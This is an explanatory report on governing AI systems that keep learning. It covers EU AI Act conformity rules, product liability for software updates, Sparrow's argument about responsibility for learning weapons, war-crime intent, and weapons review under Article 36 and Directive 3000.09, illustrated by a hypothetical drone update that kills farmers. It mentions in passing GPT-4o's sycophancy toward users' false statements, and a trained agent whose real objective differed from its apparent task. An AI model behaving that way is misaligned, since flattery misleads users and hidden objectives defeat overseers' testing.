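The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and some systems used in areas such as hiring. Before selling one, the provider, usually the company whose name is on it, must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

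Article 43 makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to the system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This is close to the FDA's approach, but Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write only that "sensitivity may vary between 85 and 95 percent". Until standards settle the question, Khan and Saeed would treat retraining as substantial if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the documentation. That is a cautious reading, and if regulators applied it strictly, the exception would cover little.

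Khan and Saeed also consider a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care and runs on another company's language model. When that company retrains its model, the chatbot starts ranking patients differently, although the organisation running it has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification and return to the last validated version during the new assessment. Contracts matter because the organisation may not know that the model has changed. In 2026 the EU strengthened the duties that original providers owe to companies that modify or repurpose their products and so become providers of high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing where the new provider needs these to comply. If it does not, it risks a fine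 of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The wrist software could develop this kind of feedback loop if the company used radiologists' reports as training labels. A hurried radiologist may accept the software's mistaken finding that a wrist is healthy, and the next version would be trained on that mistake. If the company labelled its test set in the same way, the test would miss the problem too. The company could avoid this by taking some of its labels from later scans or from radiologists who had not seen the software's output.

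High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their life, partly so that people can identify substantial modifications. Khan and Saeed think medical logs should include the model's version, its inputs and outputs, and any time a clinician overrode the model. Providers must monitor how the system performs in use, but the Act generally requires them to keep logs for only six months, compared with ten years for technical documentation. A patient who learns after two years that software missed her tumour might be able to get the approved limits but not the record of what the software did with her scan.

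### Later dates and a military exclusion

These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. An amending regulation, which Cooley says entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The EU also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime and will put AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

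The Act would probably not help the executive stranded in Matthias's office tower. It covers lifts, but the amended text excludes AI used solely to improve performance or efficiency from the high-risk category, unless a malfunction could endanger health or safety. Software that only shortens waiting times would normally not count as high-risk.

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone that learns to recognise vehicles on a battlefield therefore needs no conformity assessment under the Act, and any retesting depends on the military's own rules. If a police force later used the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the Act could apply to that use.

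### Who pays when a product has learned

Approved limits determine whether a company may sell an update. If the update misses a patient's fracture, she can seek compensation in the EU under the Product Liability Directive of 2024. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

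Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. That made sense for a kettle, but it would let a company that retrains its model every month escape liability for defects it introduced later. The new directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update, the lack of a necessary safety update or a substantial modification, as long as this was within the manufacturer's control. Control includes being able to supply updates. This closes much of the gap that Hilbert identified in how product law treats behaviour after deployment.

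Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Matthias had treated unpredictability as an excuse for the manufacturer, but under the directive it is closer to a risk that the manufacturer chose to sell.

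One defence preserves part of his argument. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge, while it controlled the product, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This test is demanding because it depends on what was discoverable, not on what the company's staff knew. Countries can also remove the defence for some or all products, subject to the directive's conditions.

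The rules on evidence may matter most to patients. If the woman with the missed fracture presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and version history, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

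She might still lose. A program with 92 percent sensitivity misses 80 fractures in every 1,000, so a single miss does not prove a defect. Her case would be stronger if the version history showed that an update had made the program worse at finding fractures like hers. The company could respond that the update had passed its approved tests, which would help its defence but not guarantee success.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the novelist whose e-book loans fell when a library changed its reward would have no claim. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier to bring fault-based claims over AI.

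Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. But under the preamble, a substantial modification, including one that results from continuous learning, counts as a new release, so a large enough update could bring an older product under the new rules.

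### Objections from industry and from patients

Companies mostly object to delay and overlap. A study for the European Parliament gave them some support. According to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025), it found that the EU's digital laws together "deter uptake, delay time to market". *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that useful improvements could be slow to reach patients without well-designed change plans. For example, the maker of the intensive-care monitor in the FDA's examples may have a device that gives doctors an earlier warning but cannot yet sell it for that purpose. The FDA's position is still reasonable, because a false prediction could lead doctors to treat a healthy patient, and nobody has tested for that under the plan.

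Technology trade groups also opposed treating software as a product under the liability directive, and worried about having to disclose trade secrets. Consumer groups thought the directive did too little. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, wanted companies to have to prove that their products were not defective, and wanted to abolish the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge. The case for BEUC's first demand is stronger for learning systems than for most products, because only the company can compare the version that caused an injury with the one before it. The disclosure rules partly meet that demand.

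In the United States, the debate is partly about oversight after release. The FDA does not intend to re-review changes that follow an authorised plan, so patients depend heavily on the maker's own tests and records. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want the FDA to have new powers to monitor AI devices in use, while others think its existing powers are adequate. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs more powers. Monitoring seems worth paying for, because results on a sealed test set cannot show whether a hospital has bought a new scanner or started treating different patients.

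### Limits that somebody can measure

These rules still depend partly on designers' intentions. A US change plan must keep a device within its intended use, and the AI Act classifies medical systems largely by their intended purpose. Khan and Saeed worry that a manufacturer could avoid regulation by calling its software advisory while knowing that doctors tend to follow it. They would look instead at the software's foreseeable influence on decisions about individual patients. Even so, an intended purpose in product law is easier to check than a designer's private intentions, because it is a public statement that restricts what the company may sell.

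The approach works well for wrist fractures because a later scan can show who was right. It works less well when an average hides poor results for some patients. Both versions of Fibresolve detected only 11.8 percent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good. An update could perform worse for that group and still stay within its overall limits, so a careful regulator would ask for separate limits for each group with enough patients to test.

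Some harms from online services could also have limits. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have shown GPT-4o 1,000 confident but false statements from users and blocked any update that agreed with noticeably more of them than the previous version did. Its staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, so they knew what to measure. Facebook's 2018 ranking change would have been much harder to constrain. The goal of "bringing people closer together" has no correct answers to test against, and people setting limits that January probably wouldn't have included the share of negative posts from Polish political parties.

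## Who is responsible when a weapon learns

The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, which leaves learning weapons mainly to the laws of war, which states wrote for people who decide whom to attack. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If it also learns from experience, it may start attacking people nobody meant it to attack. Sparrow (2007) argued in *Killer Robots* that using such a weapon would be unethical because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths.

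### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, imagines a pilotless aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled that they want to surrender. There is no targeting error. Perhaps the aircraft has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could fairly stand trial for the aircraft's attack. He argues as follows:

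1. An army fights justly only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. Unless the programmers were negligent, they are not responsible for what a weapon learned to do after it left them.
3. The commander is not responsible for targets that the weapon really chose for itself.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible for the deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

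Matthias had described a similar responsibility gap in 2004. Sparrow turns it into a reason for armies not to use such weapons at all.

Sparrow defends premise 1 by appealing to respect. If nobody answers for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. Courts also could not prosecute war crimes without someone to hold responsible. But he concedes that accidents happen in every war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for a death. Premise 1 rules out only weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible. That test is hard to meet. If officers order 500 lawful attacks with a drone, and the drone makes one more that nobody could have foreseen, an officer can still answer for the deaths in the usual case.

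Sparrow also writes that someone should "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". A general could accept it in advance by promising to answer for whatever the weapons do. The relatives could then demand an explanation from the general, though it would still be odd to imprison the general for something outside anyone's control.

Premise 2 rests on two reasons. The first is that the manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If the army uses it anyway, the army takes on the responsibility, so there is no responsibility gap. The second is that the weapon learns, and Sparrow compares its programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home. But a grown child is responsible for his own crimes, so the comparison still leaves someone to blame. Unlike the parents of an adult, a manufacturer that keeps supplying updates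 can recall the weapon, inspect what it has learned and restore an earlier version, so it is more like the parent of a child who still lives at home.

The argument depends most on premise 3. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and she is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow agrees that the comparison with artillery may be close enough if a weapon is merely unpredictable. He therefore needs the weapon to choose its targets in some stronger sense, which he admits must remain "somewhat mysterious". Learning does not make a weapon choose in that sense. A target recogniser that has learned to mistake buses for tanks has become less accurate without adopting aims of its own.

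Learning weakens the comparison with artillery in another way. Gunners know roughly how widely their shells scatter. If an officer knows that one shell in 50 lands more than 200 metres from its target, she can decide whether to fire near a school. After a weapon has kept learning for a month, the equivalent figure may be unknown. An officer who used it near the school would be taking an unmeasured risk, which seems a reason to blame her more.

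Premise 4 is plausible for any machine that exists today. Sparrow thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that would trouble us if the offender turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a person's life at risk. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step, but punishing the aircraft would do little to explain why an army had launched it.

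### The comparison with child soldiers

Sparrow says that learning weapons would resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain, for the foreseeable future, somewhere between simple weapons, which make no choices, and adults, who choose more freely than children.

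The comparison between a drone and a child soldier is imperfect. *Child Soldiers*, an essay in moral philosophy, considers whether these children's ignorance and duress can ever make their actions permissible. A drone is not under duress and needs no excuse. Recruiting a child is also wrong in large part because it harms the child.

The law on child soldiers also counts against premise 3. Under international criminal law, an adult who uses a child under 15 to take part in hostilities commits a war crime, whatever the child then does. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the adult controlled each shot. States could similarly make it a crime to send out a weapon that nobody can adequately control. Sparrow might welcome such a law, since he thinks using these weapons is wrong. But somebody would then be responsible, at least for the decision to use the weapon.

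### Intent in the law of war crimes

War crimes are serious violations of the laws of war for which individuals are criminally liable. Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires "intent and knowledge". People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Other international tribunals have also accepted recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk, but ordinary carelessness is generally not enough.

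As worded, article 30 appears to leave little room for recklessness. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks a civilian vehicle on one mission in 200. An officer who launches it once knows that this could happen but does not expect it to. A general who approves 1,000 missions can be almost certain that it will happen at least once:

$$1 - \left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{1000} \approx 99.3\%$$

But a prosecutor would struggle to convict the general on this figure alone, because expecting an error somewhere in a campaign is different from intending to attack civilians. The laws of war also tolerate unintended civilian deaths that are not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

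A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to kill prisoners can be guilty of a war crime, and so can a commander who recklessly sends a weapon into a city knowing that it cannot tell soldiers from civilians. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a harder case, in which everyone does what they can to foresee failures and the weapon still attacks indiscriminately. Hilbert's layers would trace that attack to human choices, but to establish a crime, a prosecutor would still need to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes this as especially difficult when learning has made a weapon unpredictable.

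Human soldiers who make honest mistakes generally commit no war crime. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes that such mistakes, whether or not AI caused them, must always leave a gap in accountability. The paper replies to Kevin Jon Heller, who favours autonomous weapons partly because they would not share soldiers' biases and emotions. If human error already leaves a gap, learning weapons did not create it, though they may widen it by making errors harder to foresee or explain.

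### Commanders and states

Commanders can be guilty of crimes they neither ordered nor wanted. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if she had effective control over subordinates, knew or had reason to know of their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Crootof shows that this does not work for a weapon, because somebody under the superior's command must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot form the intent to commit one. The superior also cannot punish a machine, and may be unable to stop an attack that lasts less than a second.

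It is also unclear what would give a commander reason to know. Commanders need some alarming information, and Crootof argues that a weapon's general capacity to surprise people is not enough, since human soldiers have it too. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether an unlawful attack by one robot would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. Records of software versions could help answer this. If 40 drones run the same version, an unlawful attack by one is a warning about the other 39. An attack by one is weaker evidence about the others if each has been learning separately for a month, because the drones no longer run the same software.

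A state must make full reparation for violations of the laws of war by its forces, and no general rule requires proof that anyone intended them. Crootof would attribute an autonomous weapon's actions to the state that uses it, whether lawyers compare the weapon to a soldier or to a missile. But a particular rule may require only reasonable precautions, so not every mistaken killing is a violation.

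States often avoid admitting a violation. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, including 66 children. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, and that the crew authorised the attack despite data suggesting the plane was no threat. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, then agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy never publicly punished anyone.

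Aegis was in a mode that left the final decision to people. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* distinguishes systems of this general kind, such as Israel's Lavender, from autonomous weapons because they help people choose targets but need human authorisation. Sparrow expected this safeguard to erode as battles became faster and enemies jammed communications. He also saw that a pilot who approves an attack may be relying on a machine's mistaken identification, which is close to what happened on the Vincennes.

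### Recklessness, negligence and war torts

Several proposals would extend criminal liability. Crootof reports that the lawyer Jens David Ohlin has suggested grading war crimes, so that a reckless officer would be guilty of a lesser offence than a deliberate killer. This would suit many cases with weapons that learn. If an officer knows that a weapon has changed since its last test and sends it into a town anyway, she has knowingly taken a risk. Prosecutors would depend on records of updates and warnings to prove what she knew. A law against recklessness would still not cover people who took every reasonable care.

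Other proposals amount to punishing negligence, which means failing to guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, suggested that the rules of command responsibility might need amending. Geoffrey Corn proposed "procurement responsibility", under which the officials who buy a weapon would answer for foreseeable failures in checking it. Crootof objects that fatal accidents are so common in war that a negligence standard would make every commander a war criminal, and that prosecutors would either choose cases for political reasons or bring none. Her objection is convincing for decisions under fire, but less so for Corn's officials, who may have months to read test results.

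Stricter liability for commanders has its own problems. De Jong discusses John Danaher's warnings that it may punish people who do not seem to deserve it and that it fits badly when responsibility is spread across an organisation. A learning weapon could easily involve a software supplier, a data team, a testing unit and an officer who has never met any of them.

Crootof herself would make states pay. Criminal law is meant to stop an activity altogether, whereas tort law, the civil law of injuries, can allow useful but dangerous activities while requiring payment for the harm they cause. She would use the term "war torts" for serious violations of the laws of war that give rise to state responsibility, and would hold states strictly liable, without proof of fault, for those caused by their autonomous weapons. The same attack could be both a war tort and a war crime.

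Crootof thinks states might accept this because paying for a wrong would no longer imply criminal guilt. Between 2001 and spring 2007, for example, the United States voluntarily paid about $32 million to injured civilians and the families of those killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. But voluntary payments let the state decide who gets money and how much, and the United States' behaviour after the Vincennes attack suggests that it values this control.

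The 2016 proposal requires a serious violation, so it would not necessarily help the victims of a lawful attack. In a later article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) calls this lack of any liability for lawful but unintended harm a "built-in accountability gap". In *Implementing War Torts* (2023), she argues for a permanent route to compensation instead of one-off bodies such as the proposed claims commission for Ukraine, which help only particular groups of victims.

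Compensation would help injured civilians a great deal, but it would not fully satisfy Sparrow. A surrendering soldier's family could receive money from a foreign government and still not know who had launched the aircraft or why. War torts would better meet Sparrow's demand if the state also had to disclose the records of the attack.

### Whether a learning weapon could pass its tests

The strongest reply to Sparrow is that no state could lawfully use the weapon he describes. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (draft, November 2026), Lundgren and Wood hold that systems which learn in real time and may alter their own programs almost certainly could not pass the testing required before use. Testers cannot vouch for behaviour that a weapon has yet to learn. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and it forbids attacks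 with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target.

Lundgren and Wood are writing about definitions and don't set out to refute Sparrow, but if they are right, whoever fielded the weapon broke the law before it attacked anyone. Investigators could ask who had approved the weapon and on what evidence, without working out who had controlled its decision to bomb the column. Lundgren and Wood also deny that machines make decisions in any morally relevant sense and think machines only "execute processes", which directly challenges Sparrow's suggestion that a weapon might choose its own targets.

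Their claim about testing is a little too sweeping. A drone that may adjust only its camera's brightness, between two fixed limits, could count as learning in use, but testers could examine the whole range, much as the FDA approves specified changes to a medical device. The claim is far more convincing for a drone that can change what it recognises as a soldier. The claim also describes what the law requires, and a government that ignores the law could still field the weapon.

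Lundgren and Wood chiefly object to including real-time learning in the definition of an autonomous weapon. If every autonomous weapon learns in real time by definition, and real-time learning makes a weapon unlawful, then the definition already settles whether autonomous weapons are lawful. They criticise *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), which defines an autonomous weapon as an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to another. Its purpose must be to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack a target without another agent's intervention.

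The words "may also" matter because Taddeo and Blanchard require only that a system can change its state, not its rules. A drone changes its state when it switches from searching to tracking, and it changes a rule when it learns a new way of deciding when to switch. Taddeo and Blanchard explicitly include systems that follow fixed rules, so Lundgren and Wood are wrong to treat the definition as making every autonomous weapon unlawful. But Taddeo and Blanchard invite this misreading by giving the weights of a neural network as an example of an internal state, since a network learns by changing its weights. They also say their definition should include adaptability.

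They have good reason to emphasise learning, because it makes a weapon harder to predict and makes it harder to say who is responsible. Yet of the 12 official definitions they compared, only the French and Chinese ones stressed it. The Chinese definition also shows the danger of defining these weapons too narrowly. It lists five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, and that it learns in ways "exceeding human expectations". A ban limited to weapons with all five would miss almost everything an army might want to buy.

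Lundgren and Wood prefer a broad base definition that lawyers can add features to as needed. Their definition covers machine-based weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. States could then define weapons that learn in real time as a separate group and ban them in advance. This seems the more practical way to write rules, because weapons that do not learn would still fall under the base definition. The rules could address Taddeo and Blanchard's concern by making it compulsory to ask whether each weapon can change what it has learned after testing, and who must approve the change.

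### Learning only between missions

An army could avoid real-time learning by freezing each weapon's software during a mission. After the drones return, staff would retrain the recogniser on their recordings, test it and load the new version before the next launch. The recogniser would still learn throughout the war, but somebody could examine each new version before it was used.

With this change, most of Sparrow's argument no longer holds. The weapon comes back to its programmers every evening, so its learning does not put it beyond their control. The commander can learn its measured error rate, as a gunner knows the spread of her shells. If the army skips the tests, an investigator can ask who decided to skip them.

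However, freezing a weapon does not reveal what it has learned. The agent trained to collect a coin seemed to have learned its task until researchers moved the coin and the agent ignored it, which showed that its real objective was to run to one place. A recogniser trained mostly on pictures of tanks in woodland might similarly have learned to react to trees. Because the weapon is frozen, the fault stays the same during the mission, so a good test beforehand might find it.

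There may also be no single person who both understands a weapon's limits and expects to answer for the result. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* describes programmers who understand the limits but think that the weapon's use is the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of poor training or inexperience. Frequent updates make this situation more likely, because a commander who understood one version may know very little about the next.

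### Writing down the commander's intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" before using an autonomous system. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. A commander would decide what the system may do while it is out of contact or acting too fast for her to intervene. She would first rehearse with the system in simulations that slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that she can follow them.

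S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a directive that would describe the system, its operating conditions, its authorised missions and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep for later review. Devitt leaves the details to each country and does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

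A directive can transfer responsibility only if the commander understands what she is signing. Devitt (now Conroy) argues that someone given partial information to suit another person's agenda does not act autonomously enough to be morally responsible. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Conroy, 2024), she says that commanders must know enough about how and why a weapon works to be responsible for using it.

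Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that medical advance care directives fail to improve important outcomes, partly because patients did not imagine how their conditions would change. She replies that engineers can limit a machine, and that the machine cannot change its mind about the agreement or take actions the agreement does not authorise. This is reasonable for a fixed system, but a new target recogniser can change which objects count as targets even if the directive's wording stays the same.

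### An engagement after an update

Suppose a colonel signs a directive on Monday for six drones guarding a river crossing. They may attack armoured vehicles on the far bank until Friday, but only if the recogniser's confidence is at least 90 percent. She has studied the test results for version 7 of the recogniser, which misidentified 2 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as armoured at that threshold.

The enemy starts hiding its vehicles under nets. On Wednesday a software team loads version 8, which it has trained on pictures of covered vehicles. The new version finds many more covered vehicles and still misidentifies only 2 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles in the old test, which included no covered vehicles.

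On Thursday a drone that is out of radio contact destroys a tractor and a trailer of hay under a tarpaulin, killing two farmers. The log shows that version 8, the software on the drone, was 93 percent confident the target was armoured. When investigators run the same image through version 7, it reports 38 percent. They try both versions on 200 pictures of covered farm vehicles. Version 7 wrongly identifies 1 as armoured, and version 8 wrongly identifies 30.

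The directive shows that the colonel meant the drones to attack armoured vehicles, which is strong evidence that she did not intend to kill farmers. Together with the log, it also shows that the drone kept to the permitted place, time and confidence threshold. But it does not show that she accepted the risk the farmers actually faced, because the "90 percent" she approved was a score from version 7, and the same score from version 8 meant something different. Devitt herself warns that a recogniser can classify a cardboard cut-out as a truck with 95 percent confidence.

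Who answers for the deaths depends on what people knew between Wednesday and Thursday, as three possible accounts show.

| What happened | The colonel | The software team | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team knew that covered farm vehicles were a problem but did not tell her | Lacked a fact she needed to be responsible | Possibly reckless | Must make reparation if the attack broke the laws of war |
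| The team warned her, and she launched without waiting for more tests | Possibly reckless | Has a record of its warning | Must make reparation if the attack broke the laws of war |
| Everyone honestly relied on the old test | Probably committed no crime | Negligent at most | May owe nothing if its precautions were reasonable |

The colonel states the same intent in all three accounts, so investigators could tell the accounts apart only with the team's messages, its test results and a record of who approved version 8. In the last account, the farmers' families might receive nothing unless states adopted a compensation system that also covered lawful harm.

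The army could improve the directive by naming the exact version of the recogniser and making the colonel's authorisation lapse when anyone changes it. The drones could stay locked on the ground until somebody signed again. This would stop the team from quietly replacing the weapon she had approved. If new versions arrived every night, though, signing could easily become the kind of box-ticking that Devitt warns against. If everyone was relying on the old test, the colonel would probably have signed for version 8 on Wednesday evening, because the results in front of her were good.

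## How weapons that change are reviewed, documented and monitored

Before an army uses a new type of drone, its lawyers should have checked whether international law would forbid the weapon "in some or all circumstances". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires this check, called a weapons review, whenever a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon. The protocol does not tell states how to carry out the review or require them to publish the result. The United States never joined the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since the 1970s.

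### When an update makes a weapon new

Article 36 applies to a "new" weapon but does not define the word. That mattered little for rifles, which do not change after they leave the factory. In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advised states to repeat the review if they modify a weapon that has already passed. Taken literally, this advice covers every software patch. An army that loads a new target recogniser each night would need 365 reviews a year for one type of drone, and its lawyers would soon sign the reviews without reading them. But an army that repeats the review only when it changes the airframe or the warhead would not have reviewed version 8 of the river drones' recogniser, which started mistaking covered farm vehicles for armour.

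A more workable rule would require a new review whenever a fact that the earlier review relied on changes. The lawyers who approved version 7 of the drone relied on what it attacks, where it flies and how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. New battery software changes none of these facts, so it would not require a new review. Training the recogniser on covered vehicles changes at least one of them, so version 8 would require a new review even though it scored the same as version 7 on the old test.

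The review also has to consider where the army will use the weapon. Suppose that 10 covered armoured vehicles and 50 covered farm vehicles pass through the drones' area in a week, and that version 7 recognises 2 of the armoured ones and version 8 recognises 8. Investigators found that version 7 misidentified 1 covered farm vehicle in 200 and version 8 misidentified 30. If the drones attack everything they identify as armoured, the expected results are these:

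| | Covered armoured vehicles attacked | Covered farm vehicles attacked | Share of these attacks that hit farm vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 2 | 0.25 | 11% |
| Version 8 | 8 | 7.5 | 48% |

Almost half of version 8's attacks on covered vehicles near farms would hit the wrong target, but in an empty desert it would be the better weapon. The lawyers could therefore answer the question in article 36 by approving version 8 only for places without farm traffic, which would be better than a yes or no. The colonel would need to see that condition before she signed anything.

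### Testing and retesting under Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also does not cover laboratory work, early prototypes or field experiments, and the most advanced autonomous weapons were still at those stages in early 2023.

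Designers must build these weapons so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The US government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, so the level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on US defence legislation, cites a congressional analyst's explanation that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control.

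The testing rules are more specific. They require staff to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input. Intentions are useful because the commander has to express them as limits that a tester can measure. But the drone that killed the farmers stayed within such limits, which the colonel at the river had set.

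If a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, the directive requires staff to test it again to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. The directive does not ban a drone that alters its recogniser in flight. But nobody can retest a drone in mid-air, so such a drone seems able to comply only if the possible changes are so narrow that testers have covered all of them beforehand. In practice this comes close to the view of Lundgren and Wood, who think that weapons that learn in real time could almost never pass their tests.

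Retesting a recogniser properly takes a lot of data. Suppose the army wants to be 95 percent confident that version 8 misidentifies no more than 1 in 1,000 covered farm vehicles. Even if version 8 makes no mistakes at all in the test, the number of pictures n has to satisfy

$$(1 - 0.001)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 2{,}995$$

An army that updated its drones every night would need about 90,000 new test pictures a month, or 3,000 for each update, because developers who repeatedly see results on the same pictures start to tune the model to them. Few armies will have even 3,000 photographs of tractors under tarpaulins. They could generate artificial ones, but those would show only situations that somebody had thought of.

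The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to weapons. One of them, traceability, requires that the relevant staff understand the technology and its development, and can audit the methods, data sources and documentation. With such records, an investigator looking into the farmers' deaths could find the pictures used to train version 8 and see that none showed a covered tractor. Another principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. For a drone out of radio contact, that ability has to be on board, perhaps as a timer or a rule for breaking off.

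### Who approves the weapon, and who can waive approval

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon before formal development, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The same officials must approve it again before the military fields it, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, summarises what these officials should look for, including a demonstration that the weapon performs reliably "under realistic conditions". This arrangement is good for accountability because an investigator would know which offices had approved the weapon and what they were supposed to have checked.

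The directive's senior review may have had little use. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, noted that as of 2019 no weapon had needed the review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of "urgent military need". Such needs would arise constantly in a war where the enemy changed its camouflage every week, which is also the kind of war in which an army would most want to retrain its recognisers.

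Congress has responded by asking for more information. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon has had to explain any change to the directive within 30 days. The following year's act added annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

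That notice would be valuable because it would record which weapon received a waiver, when and why. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not notify Congress again if a waiver runs past its estimated end, and that the annual reports might omit waivers from earlier years. A weapon could therefore enter service on a six-month waiver and still be in use three years and many updates later without further notice to Congress.

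In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was due by 3 September, but no revised text seems to have become public.

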